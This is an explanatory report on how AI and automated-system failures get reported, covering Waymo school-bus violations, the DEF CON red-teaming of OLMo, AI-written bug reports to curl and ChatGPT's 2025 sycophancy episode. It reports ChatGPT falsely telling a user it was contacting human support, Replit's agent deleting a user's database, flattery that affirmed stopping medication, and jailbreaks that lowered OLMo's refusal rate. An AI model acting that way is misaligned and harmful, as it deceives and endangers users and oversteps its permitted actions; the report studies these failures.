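The news media reported the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the opening file, lists that single media report and no complaints from the public. But the investigators judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

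The school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who ignored the stop arm. After the Atlanta case, the district searched its footage for Waymo cars and found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *VIDEO: Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said that no bus driver had reported any of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

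Waymo had also been investigating, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which most of its cars received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now determine that a car waiting behind or beside a bus was in the bus's way, and move the car to make room. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such cases, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. Waymo installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

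On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company assured them, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one, a car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers' letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads for about four hours each morning and afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

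The letter had more effect in Washington, where the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company about it four days later. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked whether Waymo had paused its service, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company still declined to suspend service around schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it put the defect on the public record and committed Waymo to a remedy that NHTSA could check.

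### Did the fix work?

The five violations after 5 November are weaker evidence against the fix than the district supposed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations took place on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating its fleet. The violations after those 19 are stronger evidence against the fix.

| Date | Violations recorded in Austin | Stage of the fix |
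|---|---|---|
| 19 August – 14 November 2025 | 19 | Before or during installation |
| Reported by early December | 1 | Exact date not public |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | 3 | After installation |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | 2 | After installation |

Those dates come from the district, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, and from federal investigators. They add up to 25, which matches the number of tickets The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in early March.

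Before the fix was complete, the cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week. In the 16 weeks afterwards they recorded at most six, or about 0.4 a week. Even excluding three weeks for school holidays, the old rate would have produced about 20. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a drop, so the software probably improved, but the fix did not prevent every violation.

One reason is that the violations did not all have the same cause. The NTSB, which investigates road accidents as well as air accidents, opened its own inquiry on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case of 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop correctly. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active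 signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, which a correction to the car's predictions could not have prevented.

Some of the violations may have had other causes from the start. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had diagnosed, all from 25 September or later, while the Austin district alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November. The district's count began in August, before most cars had the faulty release.

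In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix. That may only be because the later period was much longer, so it doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after the fix. If there had been 30 incidents in the first two months and 40 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 15 to four.

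Outsiders cannot do that calculation with real figures because NHTSA's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the query. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour near school buses and has received no citations since March. But citations come mainly from places that film their buses, so a failure elsewhere could easily go uncited.

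### Was a child hurt first?

More than a year after the Atlanta incident, no child was known to have been hurt by a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions from the fault, and The Texas Tribune found in March 2026 that no child had been struck in Austin's school bus cases. The reports therefore came before any known serious harm.

A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) does not mention a school bus, and the crash appears to be a different kind of failure from Waymo cars passing school buses. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, and the agency has a standing order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. That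 order generally doesn't cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone, which is why NHTSA first learned of the school bus problem from the news.

### Why Austin's evidence was hard to dismiss

A Tesla owner who complains of phantom braking usually has only a description of what happened. The owner may not know whether the car detected a real hazard, and no law forbids a car from slowing down. The Austin school district had dated video of each violation, which anyone could compare with a traffic law that leaves little room for argument. Publicity also didn't distort the video record as it had the Toyota figures. The district searched its footage because of publicity about Atlanta, but the footage from August was as complete as that from October.

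The district could easily identify the operator because it mails each ticket to the vehicle's registered owner. Many people who encounter an AI system online cannot tell who operates it. The district also had lawyers, a police department and a duty to protect its students, so it kept counting violations after Waymo announced the fix. A parent with a phone might have recorded one violation, but could hardly have shown that the rate fell but violations continued. That independent check was probably the district's most valuable contribution, since Waymo had found the original fault through its own monitoring.

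The district had good evidence but little power to act on it. At $300 each, 25 tickets would have cost Waymo $7,500, and Pickford said the company paid every one on time. Austin's city government had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars, including near misses, in its own log since 2023. It could not order the cars off the road either, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

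The cameras also could not show whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of them. In the 12 January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Pickford said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the autumn term did not receive a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept offending. But Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which encounters far more buses than one commuter does.

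A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, for Waymo and for everyone else. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, when each incident happened and when it was reported, and how the company first learned of it. With those answers, NHTSA could estimate an overall failure rate up to early December 2025 and see how often Waymo had learned of a failure from someone outside the company. It could not tell whether the fix had lowered the rate, because it had asked for one running total of encounters per car, not separate totals for before and after the fix, and its request covered only about two weeks of incidents after Waymo finished the fix.

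## False, careless and self-interested reports in open calls for flaws

Austin's school district had video of every Waymo violation it reported, but many people who report a failure can offer only their own account. Some of them are mistaken. Others send false or careless reports for money or attention, out of anger, to hurt a competitor or as part of an organised campaign. Somebody then has to spend time separating these reports from the true ones.

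### Why people send bad reports

In 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor betting that Tesla's share price would fall, petitioned NHTSA to investigate sudden acceleration in the company's cars. He relied on complaints from owners, many of whom had crashed. NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2021 after concluding that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Sparks's financial interest was a good reason to check his claim, but settling it required data from the cars.

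A person with a grievance may report a real problem many times. In 2015 Reagan National airport received 8,760 noise complaints, and one household in Washington filed 6,852 of them, or about 19 a day, according to Eli Dourado and Raymond Russell of George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Counting households instead of complaints would have kept that one household from dominating the total.

Some people make things up for attention, including those who fake screenshots of chatbots. James Laidler, a doctor, reported to VAERS that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, to show how little the system checked reports. VAERS accepted the report, and staff later deleted it with his permission.

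Companies have also covertly promoted complaints. In 2011 Facebook secretly hired a public relations firm to persuade journalists and bloggers to write about privacy problems at Google. New York's attorney general found that a campaign funded by broadband companies sent US regulators about 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality rules in 2017, many under the names of real people who had not agreed to them. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company planting reports about a rival's AI, or of a campaign flooding an AI reporting scheme, but few of these schemes have had enough influence to be worth targeting.

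### The hackers who tested OLMo

In August 2024, 495 people at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They filed 200 reports in two days. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers judged the reports.

Participants had to show that OLMo did not match its model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. Most used a web page where they could enter prompts, run them repeatedly and write a report. The report had to identify what the card got wrong or left out and support this with figures. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not mislead the judges by showing only the failures.

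Under the *Rubric* published by AI Village, which hosted the event, judges asked whether a report described a violation of the model card, whether a published test already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. They read a report in full only if it passed quick initial checks. They sent most reports back after those checks, usually because the participant had shown a single example of a known weakness.

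One bad answer is weak evidence of a flaw in a model that is expected to give some. OLMo's developers expected it to refuse about 90% of malicious requests, so a participant who tried ten should have got about one bad answer. Six bad answers to 20 requests would be more convincing, because the chance of getting at least that many at a true rate of 10% is about 1%. But if all 495 participants had tried 20 requests each, five or six of them would have got such a result by luck. A judge can check for luck by running a new set of similar requests.

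After the first day, the organisers raised the payment for a well-supported flaw to $500 and added a $50 payment for a single prompt that produced a violation. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* says they then reassessed every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so the organisers stopped paying $50 for them.

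McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments put limits on it. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts total payments at $7,850, shared among 48 people, while McGregor and colleagues give $7,400. The top earner had nine paid reports. If each of the other 47 had at least one, the judges paid for at least 56 of the 200 reports, or 28%. At most 11 reports, under 6%, can have earned $500, because the money would not have covered more.

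One of the best reports concerned legal advice. A researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, and it made up their contents. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recounts that the judges liked the first version, which had eight prompts, but wanted 20. The Allen Institute then changed the model card to warn against relying on OLMo for legal advice. The AI Incident Database already listed two cases in which lawyers had submitted court papers containing case law invented by other chatbots, so the report came after this kind of failure had first caused harm.

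Another participant showed that a simple change to the text of malicious requests cut OLMo's refusal rate from about 90% to between 66% and 72%. The reports also led the judges to discover their own mistake in expecting OLMo's separate safety filter to block harmful requests. In the version at the event, the filter only instructed OLMo to refuse them, and OLMo did not always refuse. Participants could not see how the filter and OLMo were connected, so none of them could have identified the cause.

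All this took a lot of skilled work. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports and drew on experts in computer security and law. Two companies ran the software, and volunteers helped participants improve their reports and argue their case. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. They expect a developer that takes reports from a wider public to need more kinds of specialist, because the hackers at DEF CON mostly looked for the same kinds of flaw.

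### How AI changed reports to curl

The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have used open calls for much longer. Software companies build curl into their products, and it has many billions of installations. From 2019, the project paid people who found security vulnerabilities, or hazards that an attacker could exploit.

The bounty received 520 reports in its first six years. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, counted 78 confirmed vulnerabilities (15%), 104 ordinary bugs (20%) and 11 reports the team had marked as "AI slop" (2%). The other 63% were invalid for other reasons, so people were sending many bad reports before AI-written ones became a serious problem.

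The share of valid reports then fell, to below 5% in 2025 according to Stenberg. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyses one fabricated report, in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging record was made up. Such a report takes minutes to generate, but checking one could take the curl team hours or days. In September 2025 curl had seven people to check reports and was receiving three or four a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

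The curl team tried several simple remedies. LWN, a site that covers free software, reports that the team first asked people to say whether they had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough. In January 2026 curl announced that it would stop paying for reports.

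The bad reports mostly stopped, but the good ones multiplied.

| Period | Reports received | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520, or about 1.7 a week | 15% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week in September | Under 5% confirmed |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | "Way higher than ever before", according to Stenberg |
| October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | Typically accurate, but mostly minor |

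The figures for May come from *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), which quotes Stenberg about the strain on the team. It is hard to tell how much ending the payments helped, because AI tools became much better at finding bugs in the same months, which could explain the rise in both the quality and the volume of reports. The payments were clearly not the only reason people reported, since reports increased without them.

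Accurate reports are harder to deal with than false ones because the team can't ignore them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that dismissing real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave curl's users exposed. Many reports are duplicates, because different people run the same tools, and many describe real bugs that are not security problems. If each report takes four hours, ten reports a day would take 40 of the 56 hours that seven people working eight-hour days have for all their work.

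Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the two highest severity levels. However, public reporting lets attackers read about a minor vulnerability before curl has fixed it. Ten days after this change, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that Anthropic rated 44 of them low severity and one medium.

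### Learning from users' guesses about errors

People who report security flaws can point to a line of code, but most AI users can say only that the system got something wrong and guess why. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) examines what developers could do with such guesses.

Researchers trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, then showed some of its mistakes to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The workers wrote 163 short explanations, for example that the glasses had no rims. Another 55 reports described errors by an image-captioning model. A program called Deblinder picked out common phrases and placed those with similar meanings near each other on a map, so that "frames" appeared close to "rims". A developer could click on a phrase, read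 the reports behind it and form a hypothesis about the errors.

The developer then had to test the hypothesis, because the reports covered only failures and didn't show how often the model failed. Deblinder let the developer run the model on new pictures of the same kind, or edit a picture, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the answer changed.

Ten people with experience building AI systems tried it. Seven identified thin, clear or missing rims as a weakness, five dark lenses, and four covered eyes. Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 extra pictures, many showing clear glasses or covered faces. It did better than a version retrained with 644 ordinary extra pictures at almost every size of training set, although the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

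Ordinary people's explanations were therefore useful even though any one of them might be wrong. But the workers did not have to notice the failures themselves, and none of the failures was invented, so the experiment avoided the two hardest parts of public reporting. Cabrera and colleagues also accepted only workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 98%. The approach works best where a layperson can see the mistake, as with a photograph, and works poorly with material such as financial data.

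### What to ask for, and what each filter costs

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard report for AI flaws, so that people outside a company could describe a problem in a way any developer could use. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a working version after comparing 12 existing forms. Those forms had between seven and 53 fields, of which between four and 20 were required. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version, or whether the person had reached it through a website or another company's product. Developers need these details to reproduce the problem.

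FLARE-AI requires six answers and has up to 30 fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Later questions depend on these answers. For abuse material, where even possessing the evidence may be a crime, the form does not accept a report and directs people to the proper authorities.

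In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) present a form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. This saves an honest reporter from filling in a form for each, but it would also let one false report waste every recipient's time. They write that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the form launched as a demonstration in July 2026. Security researchers tested early versions, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more or better reports.

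A form can also filter reports by making some answers compulsory, and a scheme can add other barriers:

| Filter | Bad reports it stops | True reports it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Claims with nothing to support them | Those from people who kept no record |
| Reproducible steps | Invented bugs and chance errors | Rare failures that nobody can repeat on demand |
| Refundable deposit | Mass filing in the hope of a reward | Those from people with no reward to gain |
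| Reputation score | Those from people who often file bad reports | Those from first-time reporters |
| Automatic screening | Obvious fabrications and duplicates | New or oddly described failures |
| No payment | Those filed only for money | Those that take days of skilled searching |

Suppose a scheme pays $500 for a valid report and keeps a $20 deposit if the report is invalid. Someone who files guesses with a 2% chance of being right gains an average of $10 in rewards per report but loses $19.60 in deposits, so the deposit makes guessing unprofitable. A careful researcher who is right half the time still gains an average of $240 per report. But if the scheme pays no reward, a witness who is 90% sure loses an average of $2 by reporting. Deposits therefore suit paid bounties but would be a poor choice for collecting near misses from the public.

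Reputation scores would have helped at the OLMo event, where some participants' claims did not match their own data. McGregor and colleagues recommend them for that reason. Reputation scores are also harder to evade than curl's bans, because a new account starts with no reputation. Automatic screening is promising for claims that software can check, such as whether a function exists. It is less reliable for judging whether an answer was harmful, and the automatic scoring tools at the OLMo event confused people more than they helped.

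### The inexperienced witness with a true report

Filters strict enough to stop false reports could also stop true reports from inexperienced people. Dustin Farley is a partial counterexample. He was fairly new to AI and had never heard of model evaluations, yet he earned $2,350, the most of anyone at the OLMo event. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes asking the judges what a model card was and whether he needed to know statistics. They told him what his first reports lacked, and a specialist from the UK's AI Safety Institute taught him to run prompts in bulk. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

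Even so, Farley lost one report because he ran out of time to add the statistics. Most witnesses would have far less help than he did and no free weekend to spend on a report. The judges also began to require reports in English because they had trouble assessing answers in Japanese and Korean. Someone who found a failure that occurred only in Korean could not have reported it, however good the evidence.

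The damage also depends on how many people see the failure. Suppose a filter rejects 70% of true reports from inexperienced people. If ten of them independently report the same failure, the chance that at least one report gets through is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only one person reports it, the chance is 30%. A strict filter may therefore be acceptable for common failures but a bad idea for rare ones. The calculation assumes that the filter rejects each report independently, but a filter that requires something no witness can supply will reject all ten.

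A demand for reproducible steps would rule out many reports of near misses. Jason Lemkin, whose database was deleted by Replit's agent, could not have been expected to let the agent delete it repeatedly to support his report. It would be better to accept a short account from anyone and have the recipient look for the evidence, much as NASA's analysts contact pilots for more detail. A small volunteer project like curl could hardly take on that work, but an AI company has more staff and often has a log that shows whether its agent ran a delete command. A user who has already restored the files may have no evidence left.

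## ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy and users' reports of delusions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Users can recognise this fault less easily than an agent's deletion of a folder, because most people like being agreed with. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, so sycophantic that users ridiculed it and the company withdrew the update within days. That spring people also reported that long conversations with the chatbot seemed to feed delusions or suicidal thoughts, a more serious problem that continued after the withdrawal.

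### Five days in April

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the episode to too much reliance on short-term feedback and said almost nothing about testing. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described how the update came to be released.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while everyone else kept the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Four employees said that people in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely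 to come back to it daily.

Staff who specialise in the chatbot's behaviour also tried it, and some said that it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers worried more about tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Either way, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it trusted the trial users over its own experts, a decision it later called wrong.

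The update then lasted less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- **Friday 25 April:** Everyone had it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality, and users immediately began to complain of flattery.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.
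- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some of the complaints were jokes. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others were more alarming. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, describes a user who told the chatbot they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, and the chatbot congratulated them. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder, and the chatbot replied with affirmations about hunger. In the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's own forum, a user complained that the model was calling people "divine and chosen".

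Several of these people were testing the chatbot and did not believe its praise, which is why they noticed the fault and why their posts count as near-miss reports.

### How thumbs-up ratings hid the fault

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

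A small change in weighting can be enough. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 40% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

Thumbs ratings are also reports from the public, and they are much easier to file than a complaint. But each rating comes from the person the answer was meant to please, moments after they read it. A user who believes ChatGPT when it calls them a genius has no reason to press thumbs-down, so the people most affected by sycophancy are the least likely to report it this way.

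The A/B test had a similar weakness because a person caught up in a delusion may come back every day, making the new version look better. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use it more, but the finding is a good reason not to treat heavy use as proof of satisfaction.

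Public posts worked better because they showed the conversation to people the chatbot had not flattered. Readers of the soggy cereal exchange didn't need expertise to see that something was wrong.

### The first reports of delusions

The warnings about delusions began before the April update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar".

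In the same month, a mother in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She said her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication and warning him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. Gizmodo obtained her complaint through a freedom of information request and published it in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*.

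At the end of March, a Canadian named Etienne Brisson started a support group called the Human Line Project. According to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, a member of his family was still in hospital after a breakdown. More accounts from relatives appeared on Reddit that spring. In June, Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) described families watching relatives become delusional, and the AI Incident Database added an entry.

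The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year, including some about hard-to-cancel subscriptions and bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo could not verify them because the agency had removed the names. Some are hard to believe as written. One person says that OpenAI stole their "soulprint". Another, who had asked ChatGPT to confirm that they were not hallucinating, sent a statement presented as testimony "from within the system itself".

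An incoherent complaint may be a sign of the harm in question even if every statement in it is false, but a screener who checked only whether such claims were true would discard it. The complaint alone cannot show whether the chatbot caused the person's condition or an existing illness shaped what they typed, so someone would need to follow it up.

ChatGPT also interfered with the reporting. A user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure told the FTC that they had waited for help because the chatbot said it was contacting human support staff every hour, when it had contacted nobody. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that other users in distress wrote to Kashmir Hill, one of the Times reporters, because ChatGPT had recommended her. Since the chatbot's advice prompted some of the messages Hill received, their number is a poor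 guide to the number of cases.

### Deaths, lawsuits and disputed causes

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself on 11 April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, in the first wrongful-death case against the company. OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context, and that its own response included difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances.

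Seven more lawsuits followed in November, with allegations ranging from dependency to suicide. One plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, says ChatGPT drew him into delusions. According to his complaint, filed by Tech Justice Law (2025), he had previously used it as a work tool, sending 10 to 20 messages a day through March.

The April update cannot have caused the earliest cases, although many people blame it, because the March emails and Raine's death came before it. Earlier updates may have contributed. The version that OpenAI restored on 28 April dated from late March, and Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI's two accounts mention neither this nor the March emails. The company kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding, so users still had a sycophantic chatbot after the rollback.

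Sycophancy is only one of the suspected causes. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* reports that some affected users blame a memory feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and that people have had similar crises with Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, considers the April episode the clearest evidence that companies can shape users' beliefs. The episode is good evidence that an update can change how a chatbot treats everyone at once. To show that the update made more people ill, researchers would need to compare the number of breakdowns before, during and after the episode, and nobody has published such a comparison.

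Even the name is provisional. Hudon and Stip (2025) use "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label and do not propose it as a diagnosis.

### How much warning was there?

| Date | Event | Who learned of it first |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A Belgian man kills himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai | His widow |
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, kills himself after months of using Character.AI | His family |
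| March 2025 | Users describe revelations from ChatGPT in emails | OpenAI's leaders |
| March 2025 | A mother in Utah complains about her son's delusions | The FTC |
| End of March 2025 | The Human Line Project starts | Other affected people |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | His family |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic update | ChatGPT users |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue, and OpenAI releases GPT-5, a less sycophantic model | The public |
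| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates from its logs | The public |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits; the Times counts nearly 50 crises, with nine people hospitalised and three dead | The public |

For ChatGPT alone, the March emails came between 11 and 41 days before Raine's death, depending on when in March they arrived. But the emails described revelations, and nothing published about them suggests they mentioned suicide. If they belong to a separate failure mode, they were not a warning of his death.

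Reports of delusions gave almost no advance warning of serious harm. Brisson's relative was in hospital by the end of March, and the Utah complaint describes a breakdown already under way. If the failure mode is defined to include chatbots in general, serious harm came about two years before the reports.

The reports still came early enough to protect people who fell ill later. OpenAI released GPT-5 about five months after the emails, and much of the harm the Times describes happened in between. RotaShield was off the market within five months of VAERS receiving its fourth report of bowel obstruction. But doctors could stop using the vaccine at once, while OpenAI had to work out what was wrong and retrain a model that many people loved.

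Earlier signs also appeared in how people used these products. The statistical replay of Reddit posts triggered an alarm about ChatGPT and therapy in October 2024. Years before that, users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, wrote on forums that they needed their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

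### What OpenAI found in its logs

OpenAI already had the conversations, but in early 2025 its investigators searched them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for psychological distress. The Raine family's complaint alleges that an automated system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of severe distress, as shares of weekly active users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

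| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added. The last column is only a projection. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave the total of 900 million in February 2026 but did not update the shares, which may have changed along with the model.

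Because the signs are so rare, a small change in the false-positive rate changes the estimates a lot. Suppose 0.07% is the share of users that OpenAI's software flags, and the software catches 80% of real cases. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, about 240,000 of the 560,000 flagged users are false positives, and the true number of cases is about 400,000. If it wrongly flags 0.06%, about 480,000 are false positives and the true number is about 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives, but the post does not give the error rates needed to choose between these estimates.

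Even a perfect count of distressed users would include many whose illness is unrelated to ChatGPT, since around one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia and the product has 800 million users. Measuring its failures requires knowing how often it made things worse. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65%, but it did not publish the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 40% to 14% or from 4% to 1.4%.

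### What complaints and logs each miss

Complaints would have been useless for estimating these numbers. The 93 complaints sent to the FTC in a year covered all subjects and equal one for every 6,000 people in OpenAI's estimate for a single week. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* puts the total for several major AI companies at about 200. The Human Line Project had gathered 376 cases from users of many chatbots by April 2026.

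Logs can also reveal people whom nobody reports. In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as a warning, but management decided not to tell the police, according to The Decoder. Months later Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had a warning well before the shooting without any report from the public, and the failure was in how it responded.

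But chat logs don't record what happens to a user outside the conversation. The Observer reported on Jim, a British sign-maker who came to believe that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. His partner saw that he had stopped sleeping and seemed drunk. In April 2025, after he damaged a neighbour's property to force someone to assess him, doctors detained him in a psychiatric hospital. He kept sending Grok strange questions from there, and it responded as if they were interesting puzzles. To xAI, these exchanges could have looked like a philosophical game.

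Jim's family could see how ill he was but did not know why. They encouraged him to use his laptop because it kept him still, and the hospital let him keep his devices. Months passed before anyone connected his illness with the chatbot, and he recognised the pattern himself after reading about the Human Line Project. The family's account and the log would have been far more useful together than either alone.

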